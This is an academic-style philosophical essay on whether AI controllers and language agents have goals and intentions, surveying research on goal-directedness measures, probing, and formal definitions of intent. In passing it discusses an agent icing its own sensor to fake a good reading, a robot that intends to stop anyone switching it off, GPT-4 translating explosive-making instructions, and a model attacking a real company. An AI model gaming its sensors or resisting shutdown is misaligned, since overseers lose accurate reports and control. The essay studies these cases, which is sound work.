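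If the reinforcement learner's weights no longer change, it will generally fail too, but its training process passes, because training with the new wiring would produce the opposite policy. The fixed loop adapts only if a person notices the change and rewrites the rule, whereas the reinforcement learner needs only further training, even if nobody finds out about the wiring. By this definition, the fixed loop is never an agent, but the learning controller is one if the hospital lets it keep training after installation.

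A language agent might pass even with frozen weights because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, language models can learn from examples in their prompt. If the agent reads in its log that the room warms up each time it raises the setting, it may try lowering the setting instead.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is plausible, and it explains why people readily say that a thermostat wants a warm room. But a process can have a different goal from its product. A training process that adapts to whatever raises reward is directed at reward, whether or not the controller it produces is. The test also wouldn't satisfy Block, because his table could include rows for histories in which higher settings warm the room, and it would then appear to adapt.

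### Measuring how much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices if we suppose that it pursues a certain utility function $U$ than if we guess at random. Real agents make mistakes, so they don't compare the system only with a perfect one. For a single decision $d$ in a situation $s$, they consider every policy of the form

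$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it picks the better option more and more consistently. The system's score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting policy minus that of random guessing among the $n$ options:

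$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \log \frac{1}{n}$$

Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards it 80% of the time, so the score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

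Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. In an experiment with a small grid world, enlarging the target area lowered the score of an optimal policy for reaching it, because more policies would have done well. A system that can't affect an outcome always scores 0 for it.

A system's score for goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcomes researchers consider. If they allow any goal about the system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because we can always suppose that it wanted to produce exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If researchers leave out the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

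One of their theorems shows why goals about distant outcomes are particularly hard to identify. Suppose that once we know the air temperature in the cold store, knowing the compressor settings doesn't help us predict the state of the vaccine vials. The theorem then implies that the controller scores at least as high for goals about the air as for goals about the vials, even if its only goal is to preserve the vaccines. This measure could therefore never show that the controller's goal is the more distant one.

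A low score can also reflect lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. It tested then-leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

### A language agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal states. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model could always see the whole map. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids and compared its moves with the best possible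 ones.

The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It never made a mistake on open floors and was right 67% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model responded to the structure of the task rather than to accidental features of particular maps.

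The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs with no door, where the key was useless, and 75% of its mistakes in those grids were moves towards the key. One explanation is that keys matter in most games people write about. The goal "reach the goal square" does not by itself explain this behaviour.

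To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. Before the model began its written reasoning, the best type of probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but it often missed walls. After the reasoning, the contents of the squares were harder to recover, but the model's next move was easier to predict. A separate probe predicted it 66% of the time, compared with 42% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing.

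The researchers also compared the model's moves with the recovered maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the recovered map. They suggest that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is sensible, because someone who is mistaken about the route may still be trying to get home.

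The evidence for it is weaker than the figure suggests. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the map can't contain everything the model used. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra position also makes a move more likely to count as optimal by chance.

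Their attempts to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations were less successful than those with Othello-GPT. They replaced some activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the positions of the grid's text or just before the answer. They saw no effect when they changed a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map. The probes therefore show that information about the goal square was present, but not that the model used the particular states they read to make its choices.

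Even a successful intervention on the map would not identify the model's goal, because a state that records where the goal square is has a descriptive function. The model would need the same information if the prompt told it to avoid that square. To find the goal, researchers would have to find what makes the model approach the square instead of avoiding it.

### Whether a language model is stable enough

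Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, but say the evidence on whether they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. Such dispositions matter on almost every theory of belief and desire. If small changes to a prompt produce completely different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as using different means to reach the same end.

Games provide some suggestive evidence of goals. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A 2024 study by Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder, though GPT-4's offers didn't change. This may show planning that takes the other player into account, but we can't tell from a few such games how well the same strategies would hold up if the wording changed.

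One response is that each conversation creates a new agent. A model could want to win at chess in one conversation and have no interest in chess while writing poetry in another. This response works well for the cold store, where we mainly need to know whether the agent will keep pursuing the same outcome while it controls the room. It helps less if the agent behaves differently when a technician rephrases the log.

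The other response is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this possibility without endorsing it. It may fit any behaviour, since almost anything a chatbot does might please some user. To test it, researchers have to identify, before seeing the results, cases in which a model pursuing some other goal would displease its user.

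### Many goals for one behaviour

Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which both *AI Wellbeing* and Goldstein and Levinstein cite, show why it is difficult to infer goals from behaviour alone. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Each definition relies on the other. If an agent chooses the action with the highest value of

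$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

its choice reveals only which action came out on top. Different combinations of beliefs $P$ and goals $u$ can produce the same choice. A controller might therefore ice its thermometer because it wants a low reading, or because it is wrong about what the ice will do.

Smith and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. Its apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt, and it may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Saying that its goal is to "reduce training loss" helps no more than saying that an animal's goal is to "leave many descendants", because the model and the animal need not think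 about these things at all. And when a model only talks, its statements are its only actions, so we can't catch it acting against what it says.

The last problem is less severe for language agents. If an agent writes that the vaccines matter most and then switches off the compressor to save electricity, its action is evidence against what it wrote. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers study systems that act. They think current examples are often too simple to settle which goals a model has, but they don't think the difficulties make it impossible to attribute goals to models.

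Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main argument is that we can always describe a goal more finely, by adding another condition and asking whether the system has the goal with or without it. For example, a mouse running towards some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

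Experiments can settle some of these questions. We can replace the cheese with bread, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. An engineer can test whether a controller's goal is to keep the room between 2 and 8 °C or only to have it in range when an inspector visits. Other conditions may never affect what the system does, and then there may be no fact about whether they are part of its goal. People's mental states can be imprecise in the same way. Smith and colleagues describe someone who believes he left his keycard at home, and point out that there may be no exact answer as to whether he believes he left it in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. He still definitely doesn't believe it is at the office. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goals lack precise boundaries, but it doesn't follow that all attributions are equally good.

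Measures that compare a system with an optimal one are hard to apply when systems respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Calculating the optimal behaviour quickly becomes impractical. But a mouse can want the cheese even if nobody can calculate its best strategy.

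### What looking inside can add

Internal evidence is most useful when two goals predict the same behaviour. If a controller has one state that follows the thermometer reading and another that follows the temperature of the room, engineers can change each separately and see which change alters its commands, without waiting for ice on the probe to make the reading wrong. MacDermott and colleagues expect that if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might identify what it pursues in new situations as well as familiar ones. Conclusions drawn only from its behaviour in familiar conditions may not hold in new ones.

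Researchers need some idea of what counts as a goal before they can look for one. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their activations. The method labels networks as goal-directed if they were trained with infrequent rewards, and as not goal-directed if the rewards were frequent. The classifier may detect the difference between the two training methods rather than goals, so its accuracy can't show that the labels are right.

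A more convincing discovery would be a state that works like an adjustable target. Suppose engineers could change a state in the language agent so that the agent tried to hold the room at 12 °C instead of 5 °C. If the agent also gave technicians different instructions, ordered different repairs and stopped treating 11 °C as a problem, the state would be guiding many kinds of action towards one outcome. Representationalists would take this as strong evidence of a goal, and Dennett could welcome it as an explanation of the pattern. If engineers searched for such a state and found none, the agent might have no goal, or it might be like the chess program, whose discovered attacks are predictable although nothing in it represents them.

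## What an intention requires beyond a goal

Even if engineers find an adjustable target of this kind in the language agent, a critic can accept that the agent has the goal of keeping the vaccines cold and still deny that it intends to do so. The critic thinks the agent lacks something that intention requires, and philosophers have given quite different accounts of what intention requires.

### Knowing what one is doing

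In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" in a sense that calls for a reason for acting. If we ask a technician why she is carrying boxes across the yard, she might answer, "To get the vaccines into the other store." If we ask why she is standing on the hose, she might say she hadn't noticed, in which case the question doesn't apply. The agent need not be able to answer aloud, since Anscombe thought animals have intentions too.

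The technician knows what she is doing without having to watch herself. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. If the technician takes the boxes to the wrong store, the mistake is in what she did, as it is when a shopper's basket doesn't match his list.

A language agent readily answers the question "Why?", but the greenhouse controller gave a reason that could not have guided its settings. Even a correct answer might come from rereading the log, and a stranger could explain the commands the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by inserting representations of known concepts into a model's activations and measuring how this affected its reports about itself. In some situations, models detected the inserted concept and named it correctly. They could also, to some extent, recall earlier internal states and distinguish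 them from text they had read. So some of what models report about themselves doesn't come from the transcript, but detecting a concept is much less than knowing that one is cooling a room, and why.

Language models have an odd approximation to practical knowledge. In pretraining, the next token was already in the text, and the model's probabilities had to match it, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example. When the model controls the cold store, a token usually appears because the model gave it a high probability, which makes the probabilities more like the shopper's list. But they concern only the next token, so the room could warm up even if the model had given a high probability to every token it produced.

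### Reasons as causes

Davidson's account requires less of a machine. He argued in 1963 that we act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what we do. The technician wanted the vaccines to stay cold and believed that moving them would keep them cold, and this desire and belief together caused her to pick up the boxes. A controller could meet this condition without knowing anything about itself if it had a directive state and a descriptive state that together caused its commands.

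Davidson saw that this was not enough. He imagined a climber who realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't make it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. This could happen in a controller too. Suppose it calculates that it should start the second compressor, and the calculation heats its circuits until a relay sticks and starts the compressor. The controller's goal and its model of the room caused the room to cool, but only by accident.

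The usual response is that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, but there is no generally accepted account of what the right way is. For a machine, engineers can at least check whether the command depends on the content of the goal. If the target had been 12 °C, a working controller would have left the second compressor off, whereas the stuck relay would have started it anyway. This test catches obvious flukes, but it may miss the more elaborate ones that philosophers have devised.

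*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) counts an action as intended if the agent had at least two options and expected this one to be at least as good as any other. The definition handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Given what Louis believed, he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so by this definition he didn't intend to.

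The climber's case is harder, because letting go may have been his best option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that by the time he let go, he had no alternatives. This is plausible, but then we can apply the definition only after deciding whether the climber had a choice. The same is true of the controller with the stuck relay.

### Commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that an intention commits the agent in a way that even a strong desire doesn't. A manager who has decided to move the stock on Friday may still want to leave it where it is, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. She also won't reconsider the decision unless something changes.

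Once a person has decided to do something, she faces demands to find a way of doing it and to avoid conflicting plans. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* that these demands are partly standards of rationality and partly causes of what people intend. It would be irrational to intend both to meet a friend for lunch and to be on a plane at that time, and because people are sensitive to this, they rarely form both intentions.

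Bratman thought that people need commitments because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own future actions. A controller that recalculates the best setting every minute has less need of them. It could be very good at keeping vaccines cold without ever settling on a plan, so on Bratman's account it could have a goal without an intention. The difference would show if a fault had two equally good repairs, each taking several hours, and small changes in the readings kept reversing which one looked better. A controller that starts afresh each minute might keep switching between them, while one that had committed to a repair would finish it.

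### Intended effects and side effects

Intending an outcome also requires trying to bring it about, not merely expecting it. Most formal work has concentrated on this distinction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

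They generalise this by saying that an agent that does $a$ intends to cause an outcome if some other action $a'$ would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. A controller that runs the compressor all night to keep the vaccines cold would still do so if the hospital were certain to get a high electricity bill either way, so the bill is a side effect.

Some legal definitions of intent are broader and include indirect intent. Under these, someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it may count as intending the passengers' deaths, because the deaths are almost certain. Ward and colleagues leave out indirect intent because they want to capture the agent's reasons for acting.

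One outcome is not always reason enough. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would do. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive. In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative and $Y$ the set of variables it may intend to influence. Then $Y$ must satisfy

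$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The right side is the expected utility of the alternative if the variables in $Y$ still took the values they would have had under $\pi$. The full definition can also limit the guarantee to particular circumstances. For example, a recommendation algorithm may intend a user to keep watching, but not on nights when the user falls asleep with the app open, because the video would keep playing regardless of what the algorithm chose.

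### Guaranteeing the reading, then the temperature

The two agents that disagreed about icing the sensor make a good test case. Leave icing aside, so that each can either cool the room, at a cost of 0.10 and with a 0.95 chance of success, or do nothing, with a 0.10 chance. Let "guaranteed" mean that doing nothing produces the result that cooling would have produced:

| | Cooling | Doing nothing | Doing nothing, reading guaranteed | Doing nothing, temperature guaranteed |
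|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility over the reading | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Utility over the temperature | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

If we guarantee the temperature, both agents would rather do nothing. If we guarantee only the reading, the agent that cares about the temperature keeps cooling, so it intends the temperature and not the reading. Only this second test distinguishes the two agents.

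The definition implies that the agent that cares only about its reading also intends to cool the room, because cooling is its means of getting a good reading. Ward and colleagues want this result. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off first. A machine whose ultimate goal concerns only its inputs can therefore intend things in the world. But it would stop intending to cool the room as soon as it found that icing the sensor was easier.

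If a technician secretly replaces the thermometer with a box that always reports 5 °C, both agents stop cooling, including the one that cares about the temperature, because it now believes that the room is cold. The test therefore works only if the agent knows that the reading no longer depends on the room. A technician could tell the language agent this in the log, but a reinforcement learner that knows only its readings would need more training with the new box to learn it.

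Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every change to its environment and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. The fixed loop doesn't meet the behavioural definition, because it never changes its rule. Yet in their tests of GPT-4, they counted any reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. By a similarly relaxed standard, the loop would meet the definition, because it switches the compressor off when someone else cools the room.

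Researchers applied the behavioural version to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. GPT-4, instructed to make a user say "banana", dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

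In a more awkward result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. Similarly, if the cold-store log included a note that the room would stay at 5 °C whatever happened, the agent might conclude that engineers were at work and that it should leave the equipment alone.

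The definition also explains little about commitment. Ward and colleagues claim to capture it, because an agent that chooses a whole policy has fixed its future decisions. But their model contains only one decision, so the agent never gets a chance to reconsider, and they are assuming the stability that Bratman thought an intention had to provide.

### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already proposed that an agent intends to affect a variable if it would have no reason to act once the variable had the value the action would give it. They add that the agent intends the variable to take the best value it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that this can be a value the agent cannot influence. If the best result for the recommendation algorithm is a user who falls asleep with the app open, the older definition implies that the algorithm intends this and doesn't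 intend users to watch what it recommends.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their results depend on how we model the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If it has only a variable for his death, the agent intends the death. They suggest that the second model fits someone who can't imagine the collision without the death.

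Likewise, in the cold store, an engineer who draws a causal diagram with a single variable for temperature can't ask whether the controller intends the reading or the room's actual temperature. A diagram used to study what the controller intends should contain the distinctions the controller makes, and finding those may require looking inside it.

Even a diagram with both variables can mislead. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.2 to the temperature and 0.8 to the reading. If we guarantee only the reading, doing nothing is worth

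$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.78$$

This is less than 0.85, so the agent keeps cooling. If the temperature were guaranteed, the agent would stop, because a good reading would follow. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends only the smallest set of variables that would be enough, if guaranteed, to make it stop. This agent therefore intends only the temperature, although it gives the reading four times as much weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with the same structure, in which a student studies for good grades and the job they lead to but does not count as intending to get the job.

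They solve this by adding a variable that separates the means from the end. In the cold store, we could distinguish the vials' temperature, which the agent values, from the air temperature, which affects both the vials and the probe. The agent would stop if the vials' temperature and the probe's reading were both guaranteed, but not if only one were, so the definition now counts both outcomes as intended.

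### Plans inside a language model

Williams compares states inside language models with human intentions on five points: whether they direct behaviour, how far ahead they reach, how abstract they can be, whether they commit the system and whether they take part in planning. One of his examples comes from experiments by Eric Todd and colleagues. If a prompt contains pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a language model forms an internal state that makes it produce opposites. When the researchers inserted this state into the model as it processed the word "common" on its own, the model produced "rare". Other states made models translate words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries. Each state directed the model towards a kind of task, much as someone can intend to find a well-paid job without having a particular one in mind.

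His other example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

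These features helped determine how the line ended. When the researchers suppressed them and strengthened a feature for "green", the probability of the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. According to Williams, the "rabbit" feature also shaped the words in between, so that the line led up to its ending. This looks like a small piece of means-end reasoning, with the earlier words as the means and the planned ending as the end.

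Lindsey and colleagues found features of this kind in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan the others or their method missed the plans. They traced connections in a simplified substitute for the model, and this gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions in the original model are stronger evidence than these connections.

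Williams calls the overall result a mixed bag. He thinks the case for planning is fairly strong and the case for commitment is the weakest. The rhyme experiment suggests one reason why. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which is more like considering two options than having chosen one. The chosen word also had to last for only one line. It did, but a language model doesn't revise its earlier activations as it writes, so this doesn't show that the model would have kept the word if given a reason to change it.

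He also questions whether such states have the function of directing behaviour. In pretraining, the model only predicts text that someone has already written. If training kept the "rabbit" feature because it helped predict rhymes, producing rhymes may be a side effect rather than the feature's function. Training that rewards a model for what it writes would weaken this objection.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match internal features with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that research should start from behaviour. Commitment is a good example of why behaviour matters, since it consists largely in what an agent does when tempted to change course. But in the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model's moves alone would not have revealed that its internal states shifted from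 encoding the grid towards encoding the next move as it reasoned. We would at least expect such a shift if the reasoning were settling what to do.

### Plans in a file

A language agent can also keep its plans outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* describes agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent kept a file of what happened to it. A program selected the important memories and gave them to a language model, which wrote a detailed plan for the day. The plan guided the agent's actions, but the agent could revise it when something unexpected happened.

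One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers to plan it. This is much closer to Bratman's description than a rhyme is, because the agent had an end, worked out the means over a long period and coordinated with others.

It is less clear whether the agent was committed to the party or only kept being reminded of it, because the program put the goal into every request for a plan. A stricter test would offer the agent something attractive at the same time as the party and see whether it declined because of the clash. In the cold store, a language agent might write in its file that it will have the stock moved on Friday at noon. That sentence serves most of the functions of an intention if the agent then refuses a large delivery for that time, finds a van and asks for more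 staff, but not if it accepts the delivery.

### Whose intention it would be

If the language agent does intend to move the stock, it isn't obvious what has the intention, but the network is a poor candidate. The same weights may serve a careful manager and, in a security exercise, a saboteur trying to warm the room. If both intentions belonged to the network, it would intend incompatible things all the time. The weights also haven't changed since training ended, so they contain nothing about this Friday.

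The intention might instead belong to the character that the network plays. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, has suggested thinking of a chatbot as role-playing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) offers an account of how this could work, claiming that to predict text, language models sometimes infer roughly what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that these inferred states influence what the models write. Given a log that a conscientious manager might have written, the model would continue it as that manager would.

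Representing someone's intention is different from having it. A novelist working out how a murderer will hide the body uses her idea of his plan to decide what to write, but she doesn't intend to hide a body. A critic can say that the model likewise represents the conscientious manager's intentions without having them. But the manager's plan in the log starts a real compressor, whereas nothing the novelist writes hides a real body. If an actor playing a doctor in a working hospital prescribed real drugs and changed the dose when patients got worse, we would no longer say that she was only pretending to treat them.

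The role-play view is still useful as a warning that a machine's intentions may be unstable. If a few lines of text can turn the manager into a saboteur, the intention lasts only as long as the machine plays the manager. That would be a serious weakness on Bratman's account, though engineers can measure how easily the role changes.

When a plan lasts for days, the whole system, including its memory and tools, seems the best candidate for having the intention. *AI Wellbeing* compares the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex, and we say that a person intends to do something, not that her cortex does. The files preserve the plan, the model works out the means, and the program sends the commands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the right kinds of intentions, but most of their reasons concern the network and its training, so those reasons count less against the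 whole system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the sentences in the files are meaningless too.

A technician could change "Friday" to "Monday" in the agent's plan file, and the agent might then move the stock on Monday. Someone might object that the plan is therefore only a note, but people depend on notes too, and a colleague could make the same change in the manager's diary. The manager would probably notice, because she remembers booking a van for Friday. Whether the agent would notice depends on how well its plans fit together and whether it checks them against each other.

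### Dice and decisions

The software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so a critic can argue that even the whole system can't decide anything, because chance rather than a decision settles what it does.

This can't be a general objection to language models, since the software can always take the most likely token, as it did in Lindsey and colleagues' rhyme experiment. A random draw can also be compatible with a plan. A security guard might roll dice to set his route each night so that thieves can't predict it. He doesn't choose the route himself, but he intends to protect the building, and rolling dice is part of how he does it. Ward and colleagues similarly treat a random policy as a fixed rule that receives a private random number, so we can still ask what outcome the rule is for.

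The objection is stronger when the draw decides between different ends. Suppose the language agent is equally likely to move the stock or to repair the compressor and leave the stock in place. Before the draw, it intends neither. After the draw, the chosen words are part of the text it reads, and whether it is committed depends on how it treats them. If it books a van and stops considering the repair, the draw has started a commitment, as a coin toss might for an undecided manager. If it remains equally likely to do either at every later step, it has not committed to either.

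Small chances of abandoning a plan also compound. If an agent has a 5% chance of dropping its plan at each step and never returns to it, the chance that it is still following the plan after ten steps is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An agent that notices and corrects its lapses can do far better, even if it is just as likely to lapse at each step. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack on a real company but rarely did so again in replays, so the first stop probably didn't come from a settled intention to leave real companies alone.

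## Whether intending requires consciousness or something at stake

Suppose the language agent has states about the cold store itself, aims to keep the vaccines cold, and sticks to its plans. Some philosophers would still deny that it can intend anything, on the grounds that it has no experiences, has nothing to lose, or can't answer for what it does.

### Aboutness that comes from experience

When a technician sees a red pen on a table, the red looks to her like a property of the pen, and the pen looks as if it is at a certain distance from her. Terence Horgan and John Tienson use an example like this to argue that some experiences are about things simply because of what it is like to have them. Philosophers call this phenomenal intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a theory on which it is the source of all other intentionality.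 If that theory is right, we can argue as follows:

1. All original intentionality belongs to conscious experiences, and any other state gets its content at least partly from them.
2. The language agent has no experiences.
3. So its states are about nothing, unless they borrow their content from someone else's experiences.

The theory doesn't support premise 2, since it doesn't specify which systems have experiences. Premise 1 needs an argument too. Horgan and Tienson imagine two creatures that have exactly the same experiences all their lives. They argue that the two must perceive the world as being the same way, and so must share beliefs about what they perceive, along with many other beliefs. If this is right, experience is enough for a good deal of intentionality. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't follow that all intentionality comes from experience.

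To exclude the language agent, a defender of premise 1 has to show that causes, functions and histories can't produce content without experience. Woodward claims that causal relations alone can't do it. Others argue that only experience could make content as definite as ours is. They borrow an example from Kripke, who described an operation called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

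If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all her answers fit both plus and quus. Defenders of premise 1 think nothing about her brain or behaviour settles which one she means. They say that she does mean plus, and that the character of her conscious thought explains why.

This requires thoughts about plus to feel different from thoughts about quus, and many philosophers doubt that thoughts have any feel beyond mental images and inner speech. Even if they do, it is hard to see how a feeling someone has while adding 2 and 3 could determine the right answer for 68 and 57. The argument also implies that all the physical facts do not determine the content of thoughts, which anyone who thinks the mind is physical will reject.

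Searle reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He observed that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Someone can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Searle argued that only consciousness can determine which way a person is thinking of something. He concluded that an unconscious state is about something only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states, which he called the connection principle.

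A language agent can also treat two descriptions of one room differently, but Searle would deny that this is enough. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle had built consciousness into the idea of thinking of something in a particular way. If that idea requires only that a system use two descriptions differently, a machine can meet the requirement. If it requires that things seem different to someone, Searle has assumed what he set out to prove.

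### Intentions that nobody is thinking about

A manager who decides on Monday to move the stock on Friday still intends to move it while she is asleep on Wednesday night. Such intentions guide people for days without entering their thoughts, so a theory that bases all content on experience has to explain how these intentions can be about anything.

Searle answers that the sleeping manager is disposed to have conscious thoughts about the move, which keeps the ordinary view that she has an intention while she sleeps. Galen Strawson denies that such a disposition is a state with content. Christopher Peacocke objects to Searle's answer with the case of a man who sincerely thinks that women are as capable as men, yet regularly passes women over for promotion. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, although his conscious thoughts all contradict it. So a disposition to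 have the right conscious thoughts is not enough for having a belief, and what a person does matters as well.

Vision provides a more direct challenge. When a technician picks up a vial, states in her brain's dorsal stream, a visual pathway that helps to guide movement, adjust her grip to its size. Cognitive scientists say that such states represent the vial, even though she may never be conscious of them. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have given three kinds of answer:

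- Searle denies that unconscious states like these have any content, because they cannot become conscious. Angela Mendelovici also denies that they are really about anything, but accepts that they track things and that it can be useful to treat them as if they represented those things.
- David Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some of them may be experiences we are not aware of having.
- Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideally rational interpreter, who knew all the other facts, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The content then derives from the interpreter's experiences.

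None of these answers rules out that the controller intends outcomes. If Mendelovici is right, the controller's states may lack real intentionality, but the states that guide a person's hand so well also lack it. If Bourget and Pitt are right, a machine's showing no awareness of an experience is weaker evidence that it has none. On Kriegel's view, a controller without any experiences could have a state about the vaccines, because a possible interpreter is enough. The state's content would be derived, but so would the content of the technician's unconscious states.

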